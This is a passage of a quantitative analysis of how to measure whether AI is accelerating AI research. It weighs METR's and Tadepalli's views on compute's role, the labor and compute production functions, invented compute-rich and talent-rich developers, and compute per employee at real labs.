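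The choice of dates can also change the slope. Suppose a developer finishes two models a year apart, with scores 15 points apart. It releases the first after six months of testing and the second after one month. The releases are seven months apart, so progress appears to run at about 26 points a year instead of 15. A trend that dates public models by release and internal ones by completion would have a similar flaw at its most recent end. More frequent releases can also look like faster progress. Epoch AI checked for this by repeating its analysis with scores filled in between releases, and its conclusions stayed the same.

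### Does this measure reward buying chips?

When output is divided only by time, a developer can raise its figure by buying more chips, without any automation. This makes the figure a poor measure of how much AI contributes to the research. It is still suitable for someone who wants to know how quickly society must adapt, because a more capable model has the same effects whether the improvement came from extra chips or better research.

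Compute has to grow faster than before to raise an acceleration figure. How much faster follows from a definition that Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In this definition, capability depends on effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency of the training methods

Suppose training compute and the efficiency of training methods each normally triple every year, so that effective compute grows 9x. Doubling the pace means getting two years of growth, or 81x, in one year. If methods still improve only 3x, training compute has to grow 27x. By comparison, Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about 4x a year.

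A developer could greatly increase its training compute once by moving chips from experiments to a single training run. There is room to do this, since final runs made up only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Progress would jump and then return to its old trend, and someone measuring over only a year might mistake the jump for a lasting change. Anyone who publishes a figure for pace should therefore also publish the growth in training compute.

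The pace of AI progress alone can't show whether AI research is being automated. OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2024, when coding agents were still too weak to have caused the speedup. Anthropic's models began improving faster in October 2025, but in February 2026 Claude still led less than 1% of the company's research. Claude could have helped in other ways during those months, but the trend can't show whether it did.

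Automation can also keep increasing while the pace of progress stays the same, in which case a graph of capability scores would show a straight line. Cotra argues that faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so AI has to help researchers more and more just to sustain the new pace. In a simple model where labor and compute for experiments matter about equally, doubling the pace requires a researcher uplift of 4x to 9x at first. Cotra guesses that after several months at that pace the required uplift is around 10x, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report about 12x with internal models.

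Separating AI's contribution to the acceleration from the rest requires other evidence. METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, and Lifland and colleagues use that guess to derive an AI-attributable acceleration of 1.7x. METR based its guess largely on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

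## How much of the acceleration is due to compute

METR and Karthik Tadepalli disagree about how much of Anthropic's acceleration AI has caused. METR puts AI's share at perhaps 80%. Tadepalli argues that it is below half, because faster researchers give a company a reason to buy more research compute, and the extra compute then causes part of the acceleration. Comparing the two claims requires knowing how labor and compute combine, and deciding how to divide the credit between them when both grow.

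### From researcher uplift to research speedup

Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula:

research progress = labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

This is the Cobb-Douglas function again, with 0.55 as the exponent on labor. Doubling the speed of research through labor alone takes a labor uplift of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5x. Kwa's uplift of 2.83x gives a research speedup of 1.77x.

Doubling the overall pace of progress is harder, because larger training runs supply part of it, about one third by Greenblatt's estimate. If training compute keeps growing as before, then:

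pace of progress = 2/3 × research speedup + 1/3

Doubling the pace requires research to go 2.5 times as fast, which takes an uplift of about 5.3x. The required uplift is very sensitive to the exponent. The table gives it for Greenblatt's two alternatives, 0.7 and 0.3, and for the equal weights in Cotra's model.

| Exponent on labor | Uplift needed to double research speed | Uplift needed to double the pace of progress |
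|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7x | 3.7x |
| 0.55 | 3.5x | 5.3x |
| 0.5 | 4x | 6.3x |
| 0.3 | 10x | 21x |

Other estimates are also far apart. According to Greenblatt, the AI Futures Project's model implies that doubling the pace would take an uplift of around 8x. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that doubling it would take roughly ten times the uplift it was then observing, or 40x, since its staff had reported about 4x. Greenblatt is very skeptical of this. With an exponent of 0.55, a 40x uplift would make overall progress more than five times as fast. Anthropic's statement would be right if the exponent were about 0.25. Anthropic may also have used "uplift" more loosely than Greenblatt does.

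The formula describes research effort at one moment and doesn't account for new ideas getting harder to find. Greenblatt trusts it only for changes of less than about 30x in either input.

### What METR ruled out

If the pace has doubled, METR's tentative share of 80% means that AI on its own would have raised it to about 1.8x.

According to Lorica, METR is more confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. But most research compute goes to other work, such as experiments. A developer could keep its training compute growing at the usual rate while greatly increasing the compute it uses for experiments. In that case, compute would be one of the causes even though METR was right about training compute.

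METR may have looked into this too. Mowshowitz quotes a list of the data Anthropic shared. It covers metrics on pre-training and reinforcement learning, the training compute used for each, and analyses of how much AI speeds up the work. The list doesn't include compute for experiments, but it isn't presented as complete. With the redactions, readers can't tell whether the 80% includes the effect of compute that Anthropic bought because AI had made its researchers faster.

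### Tadepalli's argument

Tadepalli starts from the premise that research needs both researchers, who think of ideas and write the code to test them, and compute, which runs the tests. If AI makes researchers K times as productive, they have K times as many experiments to run, so their company has a strong incentive to buy K times as much research compute.

The incentive follows from Greenblatt's formula in a few steps. One more unit of compute adds this much progress:

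progress from one more unit = 0.45 × (labor ÷ compute)^0.55

A company should keep buying compute until the progress from one more unit is worth only what the unit costs. Suppose it has reached that point, and then AI doubles the productivity of its researchers. One more unit of compute now adds 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as much progress as before. If the price of compute hasn't changed, the company should buy more until it has twice as much as before, which restores the original ratio of effective labor to compute. Research then goes 2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 2 times as fast. Because the exponents add up to one, if researcher productivity and compute both grow by a factor of K, research becomes K times as fast.

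Tadepalli says the conclusion doesn't depend on this particular equation. The incentive to match labor with compute does hold for any production function in which doubling both inputs doubles output, because the value of one more unit of compute then depends only on the ratio of labor to compute.

If Anthropic did match its uplift with compute, a much smaller uplift could explain its acceleration. An uplift of 2x, rather than 3.52x, would double the speed of research, and 2.5x, rather than 5.3x, would double the overall pace. Cotra's estimate of the uplift needed when the acceleration began would fall from 4–9x to 2–3x.

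The measured pace could reflect either extra compute or an uplift larger than 2.83x. An uplift of 2.83x with no extra compute gives a pace of only about 1.5x, while METR's main estimate is 1.9x. The gap would close if Anthropic had about 1.9 times as much research compute as its old trend would have given it, or if the uplift were about 4.7x with no extra compute. An uplift of 4.7x is three times the 1.55x that Greenblatt guessed in April. That difference may explain why METR's result was so far above the 1.15x to 1.3x speedup that, according to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected this year.

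### How AI's share falls below half

People who agree on all the figures can still credit AI with different shares of the acceleration. Suppose that AI doubles researchers' productivity, the company doubles its research compute, and research goes twice as fast. With Greenblatt's exponents, the productivity gain alone would have made research 1.46x as fast, and the extra compute alone 1.37x. These gains of 46% and 37% add up to less than the full 100% because each input makes the other more useful. AI's share therefore depends on how the remaining 17 percentage points are divided between AI and compute.

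| How the credit is divided | AI's share |
|---|---|
| Add AI first, and give compute the rest | 46% |
| Use the exponents as shares | 55% |
| Add compute first, and give AI the rest | 63% |
| Credit AI with the compute as well | 100% |

Under the first method, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration for any research speedup above about 1.5x, which agrees with Tadepalli's conclusion. AI's share is also less than half under the second method if the calculation starts from METR's estimate. METR attributes a fifth of the acceleration to other causes, and if matched compute is part of the remaining 80%, AI's own work accounts for 55% of that 80%, or 44% of the total. Under the third method, AI's share of the same 80% is still slightly above half.

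The result also depends on the exponent on labor. If it is 0.7, AI's share is 62% even when AI is added first. If it is 0.3, the share is only 23%.

Another condition is that the company can buy more compute without driving up its cost. If each doubling of research compute makes the next unit 15% more expensive, an uplift of 2x justifies only about 1.66 times as much compute, and research goes 1.84 times as fast. AI's share is then 55% by the first method, so a fairly small rise in cost puts it back above half. The premium Anthropic paid for short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026 suggests that its costs rise when it needs chips quickly.

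### Whether research compute grew faster

Tadepalli's argument shows that Anthropic had a reason to increase its research compute. To check whether it did so by enough to raise the pace of research, we need to compare its research compute with the earlier trend, because only growth above that trend could have had this effect.

Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about 4x a year since 2023. To match a 2x uplift that arrived within a single year, research compute would have had to grow about 8x that year. Total compute spending grew 3.8x between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Even if the share going to research rose from 60% to 70% over that time, research spending would have grown only about 4.4x.

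In the third quarter of 2026, however, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute, compared with about $7.5 billion if spending had grown 4x a year from the first-half average. If short-term compute cost 50% more than compute under longer contracts, that premium would explain about $1.7 billion of the $2.5 billion difference. Some of the rest may have gone to serving customers.

These numbers favor METR for the period up to mid-2026. Anthropic's models began improving faster in October 2025, and spending in the third quarter of 2026 came too late to cause most of that speedup. But the evidence is weak because spending is only a rough measure of compute. A dollar may have bought more compute in 2026 than the earlier trend suggests. Anthropic could also have moved chips from final training runs to experiments, which wouldn't show up in its total spending.

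Compute might also have fallen below its trend if AI hadn't been useful. Growth of 4x a year is hard to sustain, and Anthropic pays for it partly with revenue from customers who use Claude to write code. If AI kept compute on trend, that would make AI more important to Anthropic's growth, but compute still wouldn't explain the acceleration, because it was already growing steadily in the baseline period.

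### Crediting AI for compute it made worth buying

Suppose a farmer buys a tractor that makes it possible to work twice as much land, then rents a second field and doubles the harvest. Without the tractor, the farmer wouldn't have rented the field, so in one sense the tractor caused the whole increase. But the tractor would have added much less to the harvest if the farmer had kept only the first field. Statisticians call the whole increase the tractor's total effect and the smaller increase its direct effect.

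A similar case arises when AI leads a company to buy more compute. In the table, an imaginary developer keeps the same staff while AI doubles each researcher's productivity. The developer doubles its research compute in response, and its research output doubles.

| Denominator | Acceleration figure |
|---|---|
| None (time only) | 2.0x |
| Researchers | 2.0x |
| Researchers and compute, weighted by Greenblatt's exponents | 1.46x |
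| Research compute | 1.0x |

Someone who wants to measure AI's total effect should divide by headcount or by time alone, because both count the extra compute as part of what AI achieved. But they also count compute that the developer would have bought anyway, so they give the right answer only if AI caused all of the growth in compute.

Measuring the direct effect requires removing the growth in compute. Dividing by research compute alone removes too much, since it gives 1.0x for a developer whose researchers have become twice as productive. The weighted denominator gives 1.46x, which is correct only if the exponents are right.

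People forecasting how better models will change the pace of research need the total effect, because companies will respond to those models by buying compute. The direct effect shows how good the models themselves are at research.

The choice matters more when compute grows a lot. In Kwa's example, research compute grows 8x in two years, researcher uplift reaches 3.52x, and research goes about 5.1 times as fast. The uplift contributes only a factor of two, so a company that counts just this direct effect would report that its research speed had barely doubled.

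As Cotra describes it, Anthropic's safety policy counts a doubling in the pace of progress only if it is plausibly attributable to AI automating research, and not to an acceleration in compute or other inputs. If a company buys more compute because of AI, the resulting progress could be attributed to both.

Tadepalli thinks the argument favors regulations that restrict research compute. In the example above, a rule that kept compute at its old level would cut the research speedup from 2x to 1.46x. The case for such a rule doesn't depend on whether AI caused the company to buy the compute, because the effect is the same either way. It depends more on how easily labor can replace compute, because a company with very productive researchers might manage with fewer chips.

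### How easily labor replaces compute

Cobb-Douglas assumes moderate substitution between labor and compute. Greenblatt thinks this is closer to the truth than a CES function in which the two are strong complements, but isn't certain. The table shows how much an uplift speeds up research when compute stays the same, for three values of σ, here applied to labor and compute. Labor starts with a weight of 0.55 in every column.

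| Researcher uplift | σ = 0.5 (complements) | σ = 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | σ = 2 (substitutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.38x | 1.46x | 1.51x |
| 4x | 1.70x | 2.14x | 2.40x |
| 10x | 1.98x | 3.55x | 4.79x |
| 100x | 2.20x | 12.6x | 35x |

At an uplift of 2x, substitution hardly matters. If the developer also doubles its compute, AI's share under the first method is 38%, 46% or 51%. At 100x, substitution matters more than anything else. When σ is 0.5, research can never go more than about 2.2 times as fast without more compute. Doubling the overall pace takes 2.5x, so in this case AI could not do it alone, however good it became.

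Lifland and colleagues used METR's attribution to derive an AI-attributable acceleration of 1.7x, which requires a research speedup of about 2.05x. Without extra compute, that takes an uplift of about 3.2x if σ is 2, 3.7x if σ is 1 and 14.5x if σ is 0.5. The first two are not far above Kwa's estimate, but the third is above even the 12x that Anthropic staff informally report. Extra research compute is therefore more likely to have contributed to the acceleration if labor and compute are strong complements.

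Economists can estimate σ from how companies respond to prices. If researchers become twice as expensive relative to compute, and companies then use more than twice as much compute per researcher, the two are substitutes. If compute per researcher increases by less than that, the two are complements. Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ for leading AI developers with two specifications and got opposite answers. Researchers and compute were substitutes in the first specification but complements in the second, which took into account how large frontier models had become.

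The same data can support both answers because the result depends on what counts as a unit of compute. Suppose researchers' pay doubles relative to the price of compute, and a developer quadruples its compute per researcher. Suppose also that frontier models grow so much over the same period that a useful experiment needs eight times as much compute.

| | Unit is an operation | Unit is a frontier-scale experiment |
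|---|---|---|
| Pay relative to the price of a unit | 2x | 0.25x |
| Units per researcher | 4x | 0.5x |
| Implied σ | 2 (substitutes) | 0.5 (complements) |

In the first column, compute got cheaper and the developer bought a lot more of it. In the second, experiments became four times as expensive relative to pay, but the developer only halved the number per researcher, which suggests that researchers couldn't easily do without them. Which column to use depends on how much developers can learn about large models from small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the most valuable methods show most of their benefit at large scale, which supports using frontier-scale experiments as the unit. But developers run many smaller tests, and they presumably wouldn't if they learned little from them.

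Estimates like these also need a reliable measure of research output. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, changing some of the statistical assumptions could shift estimates of software progress by nearly a factor of ten, and most of that progress might come from better data. Greenblatt's formula has no separate term for data. If Anthropic started buying much better training data in late 2025, a calculation with only labor and compute would wrongly attribute the resulting progress to one of them.

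Newer work hasn't ended the disagreement. In July 2026 METR published a note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham about a paper that models whether AI research could sustain its own acceleration. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* says experts disagree wildly on that question. Some expect AI systems to keep finding better algorithms in a rapid feedback loop, while others expect a shortage of compute or the growing difficulty of finding new ideas to stop it.

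### Data that could resolve the dispute

The most useful data would be a monthly record of Anthropic's research compute since March 2024, with separate figures for experiments, final training runs and internal agents. If compute for experiments began growing much faster around October 2025, Tadepalli's explanation would be far more likely. If experiment compute stayed on its old trend, extra research compute couldn't explain the acceleration.

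Anthropic's published breakdown covers only one week. If AI-driven research used about 12% of research compute that week, as EconoTimes reported, and none of this compute replaced older work, it increased total research compute by only about 14%. Matching a 2x uplift would have required far more compute for the experiments that people still lead.

Dean and Larsen's proposed log would make the record easy to produce. In their example, each entry gives the type of work, the user, the kind of chip and the number of hours. The user field could help separate jobs that people started from those that agents started. The log wouldn't show why the company bought the chips, so an evaluator would also need planning documents from the time. Compute that Anthropic ordered years ahead is less likely to be a response to faster researchers than compute it rented at short notice, although its managers may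 have expected the uplift when they signed the longer contracts.

Experiments could measure substitution more directly. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to work with one of two Claude models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8x speedup. Because everyone did the same task, the result can't come from people choosing projects that suit AI, as it can in surveys and code counts. But the pilot doesn't compare either model with unaided work, and one short engineering task may not represent research as a whole.

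A larger version could also randomize how much compute each person gets. Doubling it would reveal little, because the predictions for different values of σ are too close together. Cutting it sharply would reveal much more. With a tenth of the usual compute and the same labor, research would go at about 20% of its normal speed if σ is 0.5, 35% if it is 1 and 48% if it is 2. This experiment would also be cheap, although it couldn't show whether small experiments are a good substitute for frontier-scale ones.

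Only a leading developer could test that, and it may already have some of the data. Researchers sometimes run short of compute because a new data center opens late or a large training run temporarily takes their chips. Anthropic could check how much its rate of useful discoveries fell each time this happened. If AI helped researchers find good ideas with fewer chips, recent shortages should have reduced that rate less than earlier ones did.

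## How compute-rich and talent-rich developers compare

AI developers differ widely in how much research compute they have per researcher. Compute-rich developers have a lot, while talent-rich developers have little. A company that has been buying chips and one that has been hiring can have very different acceleration figures even if AI helps them equally.

### Two invented developers

Developer A is compute-rich. It keeps 500 researchers all year and raises its research compute from 100 units to 400. Developer B is talent-rich. It grows from 1,500 researchers to 3,000 and stays at 20 units of compute. During the year, AI doubles what each researcher gets done at both companies. Neither company exists, and the numbers are chosen to make the arithmetic easy. The formula is the one Tadepalli borrowed from Greenblatt:

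research progress = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

At A, labor (researchers times uplift) doubles, entirely because of AI, while compute quadruples. At B, labor quadruples, with a factor of two from AI and another from hiring, while compute stays the same. Progress per year therefore grows by these factors:

A: 2^0.55 × 4^0.45 ≈ 2.73

B: 4^0.55 × 1^0.45 ≈ 2.14

The table shows this growth divided by the growth in each denominator. The spending rows assume that a researcher costs $1 million a year and a unit of compute costs $20 million.

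| Denominator | Growth at A | A's acceleration figure | Growth at B | B's acceleration figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (time only) | none | 2.73x | none | 2.14x |
| Researchers | 1x | 2.73x | 2x | 1.07x |
| Research compute | 4x | 0.68x | 1x | 2.14x |
| Spending, steady prices | 3.4x | 0.80x | 1.79x | 1.20x |
| Spending, price of compute halves | 1.8x | 1.52x | 1.68x | 1.27x |
| Researchers and compute, weighted by the exponents | 1.87x | 1.46x | 1.46x | 1.46x |

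Only the last row gives the AI-attributable acceleration, which is 2^0.55, or 1.46x, at both companies.

B's 1.07x per researcher is the most misleading number in the table. Its researchers are twice as productive as before, but twice as many of them now share the same 20 units of compute. AI multiplies output per researcher by 1.46, and having less compute per researcher multiplies it by 0.73, so the two effects nearly cancel. At A, AI also contributes a factor of 1.46, but compute per researcher quadruples, which contributes another factor of 1.87. Someone who saw only the figures per researcher would conclude that AI had helped A greatly and B hardly at all, even though its contribution was the same at both.

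Dividing by compute produces the opposite mistake, because A then appears to have slowed by a third.

With spending as the denominator, B comes out ahead if prices hold steady. A's budget rises from $2.5 billion to $8.5 billion, and B's from $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion. If the price of compute halves, A's second-year budget falls to $4.5 billion, but B's falls only to $3.2 billion because B spends so little on compute. A then comes out ahead, even though neither company has changed what it does.

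A overtakes B if the price of compute falls by more than about 38% over the year. The two ways of measuring compute capacity compared earlier implied price drops of 23% and 57%, so B would stay ahead under the first and A would move ahead under the second.

The assumed cost of a researcher is also low. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff cost about $107,000 each per month in the third quarter of 2026, or nearly $1.3 million a year. That average covers all employees, not only researchers. OpenAI's UK arm had 110 staff in 2025, who cost an average of about £2.3 million (roughly $3 million) each, mostly in salaries and share awards, according to *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026). At $3 million per researcher and steady prices, A's figure rises from 0.80x to 1.01x and B's falls from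 1.20x to 1.12x, which reduces B's lead from 0.40x to 0.11x.

### Comparing starting levels

Before any acceleration, A makes 13% more progress than B in the first year. In the formula's arbitrary units, A makes 242 units of progress and B makes 215.

| First year | A | B | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 242 | 215 | A, 1.1 to 1 |
| Per researcher | 0.48 | 0.14 | A, 3.4 to 1 |
| Per unit of compute | 2.4 | 10.7 | B, 4.4 to 1 |
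| Per million dollars | 0.097 | 0.113 | B, 1.2 to 1 |

Both large leads come from A having 15 times as much compute per researcher, since 15^0.45 is about 3.4 and 15^0.55 is about 4.4. Neither lead reflects a difference in the quality of the researchers or their ideas, which the example assumes are the same at both companies.

By the second year, A has 120 times as much compute per researcher as B. A's lead per researcher is now 8.6 to 1, and B's lead per unit of compute is 14 to 1. Each company looks more efficient than the other by its preferred measure, and by a much wider margin than a year earlier.

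Comparing levels can still be informative if the evaluator first works out how large a gap the difference in compute per researcher should produce. If A's output per researcher were 5 times B's, instead of the expected 3.4 times, the remaining factor of about 1.5 would need another explanation. A might have better researchers, more uplift from AI or a lucky year.

### What happens if the formula is wrong

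The weighted denominator gives A and B the same figure because it uses the exponents that generated their progress. The table shows the effect of using a labor exponent of 0.55 when the true one is 0.7 or 0.3, Redwood Research's two alternatives.

| True exponent on labor | True AI-attributable acceleration at both | Evaluator's figure for A | Evaluator's figure for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.62x | 1.32x | 1.80x |
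| 0.55 | 1.46x | 1.46x | 1.46x |
| 0.3 | 1.23x | 1.74x | 1.04x |

A wrong exponent pushes the two companies' figures in opposite directions. If labor matters more than the evaluator thinks, the evaluator credits AI with part of B's gain from hiring and subtracts too much for A's new chips. So a disagreement about exponents is partly a disagreement about which kind of developer has automated more of its research. The ranking by time alone also depends on the exponent, because B's progress would have grown faster than A's if the exponent on labor were above two thirds.

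The tie at 1.46x also depends on using a Cobb-Douglas formula, in which a doubling of labor always has the same effect. In a CES formula, the effect depends on how much compute the researchers already have. The next table gives the research speedup from the 2x uplift before either company hires anyone or buys anything. The same formula applies to both companies and gives labor a weight of 0.55 at A's starting mix of researchers and compute.

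| σ (how easily labor replaces compute) | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.38x | 1.04x |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1.46x | 1.46x |
| 2 (substitutes) | 1.51x | 1.80x |

If labor and compute are complements, B's researchers are already waiting for compute, and doubling their productivity mostly adds to the experiments waiting to run. If the two are substitutes, B gains more than A because most of B's research output comes from labor.

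The available estimates of σ don't narrow this down. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ at 2.58 in one specification and −0.10 in the other. A negative value is impossible in the paper's model, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labor achieves nothing without extra experiments. The paper had only 27 observations from four companies. An evaluator who finds much less acceleration at a talent-rich developer therefore can't tell from that alone whether its staff use AI badly or lack the compute to benefit from it.

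The formula treats adding researchers as equivalent to making existing ones faster, which Greenblatt thinks overstates the value of B's hiring. If doubling the staff added only 50% to B's effective labor, B's progress would grow 1.83x instead of 2.14x. Its figure per researcher would fall to 0.92x, which looks like a slowdown, and its weighted figure would fall to 1.25x, even though AI's contribution hadn't changed. Greenblatt makes a similar point about compute, since many chips working in parallel are worth less than faster chips, but doesn't think it matters much in practice. If so, the formula overstates B's progress more than A's.

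The assumption of equal uplift probably favors B too, because agents run on compute. Suppose A's agents use 5 units in the second year, about 1% of its research compute. B would need 30 units to give each of its 3,000 researchers as much agent time, but it has only 20. It would have to accept less agent use, models that need less compute, or fewer experiments.

Finally, the example doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find. If the same amount of progress took 1.5 times as much research effort in the second year, every acceleration figure in the main table would fall by a third. The rankings wouldn't change, but the weighted figure would drop to 0.98x.

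### Where the real developers stand

Chan and colleagues suggest that third parties estimate researcher headcount and the distribution of compute use from public sources. Those sources allow only a very rough comparison of three leading developers.

The best compute estimates are Epoch AI's for December 2025. They count the chips used for research, training and serving customers together, in H100-equivalents. The staff counts come from several sources and dates, and include people who do no research.

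| Developer | Compute, December 2025 (90% range) | Staff | Compute per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | over 3,000 in November 2025; about 4,500 in March 2026 | roughly 390–580 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | well above OpenAI in 2025 | probably below OpenAI |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | about 940 at the end of 2024; about 5,300 in September 2026 | roughly 470 |
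| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | no firm figure | unknown |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | no firm figure | unknown |
| DeepSeek | no comparable estimate | no firm current figure | unknown |

OpenAI's November count comes from *OpenAI*, an organization chart by Palazzolo and Muppidi. The March count comes from Fortune (2026), which cited a Financial Times report that the company planned to reach about 8,000. A later version of the chart, by Palazzolo and also titled *OpenAI*, still listed roughly 4,500 in July. Either most of the hiring had yet to happen or the chart's number was out of date.

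Anthropic's employee counts come from its registration filing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). They don't include one for the end of 2025, so the 470 is based on an estimate of about 2,500 employees at that point, which assumes the company grew at a steady rate between the two known dates.

On these numbers, OpenAI and Anthropic had about the same amount of compute per employee, and the uncertainty in either estimate is larger than the difference between them. The estimates also overlap when only research and training compute is counted. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training, as did about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending, which works out to roughly 190 to 290 H100-equivalents per employee at OpenAI and 280 at Anthropic.

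The invented companies differ by a factor of 15, far more than these two do. Even if one of these two had twice the other's research compute per researcher, the formula would predict only 1.37 times as much output per researcher. A much bigger gap in their published figures would have to come from something else, such as different definitions or a real difference in how well they use AI.

Google DeepMind is probably more talent-rich than either. In 2025 both companies still had far fewer staff than DeepMind, according to Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub*, while DeepMind probably had slightly less compute than OpenAI. The staff counts may understate the contrast. Epoch AI's notes on the staff data say that many OpenAI employees do support work, and that their counterparts at Google may not count as AI staff. Some people who work on AI at Google may also be outside its AI division. DeepMind's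 compute is uncertain too. At the top of its range, DeepMind could have nearly 4,400 staff and still match OpenAI's compute per employee.

Meta Superintelligence Labs may be the closest real equivalent to A. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Meta offered top researchers enormous pay packages and promised the lab "industry-leading levels of compute". Meta as a whole owned more compute at the end of 2025 than OpenAI rented, but much of it ran the recommendation systems behind its ads and feeds. Outside estimates from mid-2025 split Meta's compute about evenly between those systems and frontier AI. Calling the lab compute-rich without knowing the size of its staff is a guess based on Meta's promise.

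SpaceXAI's compute estimate has the narrowest range because most of the company's chips are in two well-documented data centers in Memphis. The company has since agreed to rent all of the smaller one, Colossus 1, to Anthropic. Colossus 1's 300,000 H100-equivalents were about half of SpaceXAI's estimated compute at the end of 2025 and equal to a quarter of Anthropic's. If each company's research compute changed in proportion to its total compute and its progress stayed the same, the deal alone would double SpaceXAI's progress per unit of compute and cut Anthropic's by a fifth. SpaceXAI also plans to expand the other data center to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, so its total compute may rise anyway.

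DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of open-weight models, is the hardest to place. Chinese developers as a group have less compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate from November 2026 that Huawei's large data center in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. This suggests that DeepSeek is closer to B than the American companies are, but one data center is weak evidence of how many chips DeepSeek uses or how many people share them.

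Whitfill and Wu include DeepSeek in their data for 2023 and 2024, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, and they graph research compute per employee for all four. These graphs are of limited use for judging which companies are compute-rich and which are talent-rich. The headcounts, from the data company PitchBook, don't separate researchers from operations staff. To estimate research compute, Whitfill and Wu multiplied each company's estimated training compute by one third, the ratio that The Information had reported for OpenAI's spending in 2024. They call this the coarsest of their variables. Because they used the same ratio for every company, the graphs show training compute per employee on a different scale.

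The ratio is also in doubt. Denain and Wu's estimate for OpenAI in the same year implies a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. The two differ by a factor of 27, probably because the one-to-three ratio includes a lot of experimental and unreleased training under "training". A constant error of this kind wouldn't affect Whitfill and Wu's estimates of σ much, but it would greatly distort estimates of a company's research compute per person.

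### How the real developers are moving

Data on how fast these companies are growing are a little better. Anthropic's workforce grew 5.6x in the 21 months to September 2026. Its compute spending has grown 4x a year, and at that rate it would rise about 11x over the same period. Anthropic has therefore been hiring like B and buying compute like A. Whatever the growth in its research output, dividing it by headcount growth gives a figure about twice as high as dividing it by growth in compute spending. In the example, the headcount figure is four times as high as the compute figure for A and half as high for B.

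Anthropic's budget shows the same shift toward compute. EconoTimes reports that in the first half of 2026 it spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure and $3.2 billion on personnel, or $2.80 on compute for every dollar on staff. In the third quarter it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure and $1.7 billion on personnel, or about $5.80 per dollar. By comparison, A spends $4 on compute per dollar of staff costs in its first year, and B spends 27 cents. Anthropic's figures include the compute that serves its customers, whose use of Claude was growing quickly, so its research budget may have shifted less.

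Whether OpenAI is now more compute-rich than Anthropic depends on how many people OpenAI has hired. It plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, which is $11 million per employee if it still has the 4,500 staff it had in July, but only $6 million if it has grown to 8,000 as planned. Anthropic's third-quarter spending, at an annual rate of close to $40 billion, is between those two figures at $7.5 million per employee. Many of OpenAI's new employees were to work in product development and sales, so they would lower its compute per employee without taking any compute from researchers.

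The type of compute data matters as much as the headcount. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's power capacity at the end of 2025 at about 70% of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's cloud bill for the year was reportedly only a little over 40% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic's spending may have ramped up late in the year. When companies grow this fast, year-end capacity reflects a larger company than the full year's bill does, so an evaluator has to use headcounts from matching dates.

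The labels go out of date quickly too. At the end of 2023, OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents. Two years later, SpaceXAI had six times as many, the least compute of the five American labs in the table. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and in Whitfill and Wu's data, companies spend a growing share of their research budgets on it. A company can therefore go from compute-rich to talent-rich by buying chips more slowly than its rivals.

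### Small developers

A third invented company, C, has 10 researchers and 1 unit of compute. By the same formula, it makes about 3.5 units of progress a year, roughly 1.5% of what A makes. Yet it makes 46% more progress per unit of compute than A, and two and a half times as much per researcher as B. C does better on these ratios because its 0.1 units of compute per researcher falls between A's 0.2 and B's 0.013, not because it is unusually good at anything. The formula gives the same ratios to a company of any size with that mix.

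C's acceleration figure can also be large even when the added progress is small. Doubling C's progress would add 3.5 units, while a 10% improvement at A would add 24.

The formula probably overstates what C can do. In the formula, a hundredth of the inputs yields a hundredth of the progress, but some experiments can't be divided. If testing an idea properly takes 4 units of compute, C can't run the test at all, however many researchers it has.

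Random variation affects C much more than the others. Suppose C makes an average of 4 useful discoveries a year, and they arrive at random. It will make 2 in some years and 7 in others. Even if nothing about the company changes, there is a 22% chance that its count will at least double from one year to the next. For a company that averages 400 discoveries, the chance of this is practically zero. Comparing three-year totals would lower C's chance to about 6%, but C would then need six years of data to say whether its research had accelerated. Few AI companies have existed in a comparable form for that long.

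Single events also change the denominators. If C hires two people who spend their first months learning the job, its output per researcher drops by 17%. A delayed training run can have a larger effect. Suppose a small developer uses 10 units of compute a year, including 4 for a big run each December. If one year's run slips to January, the developer records 6 units in the first year and 14 in the second. With the same output in both years, its output per unit of compute in the second year is 0.43x that of the first. If a company that uses 400 units a year delayed a run of the same size, the ratio would be 0.98x.

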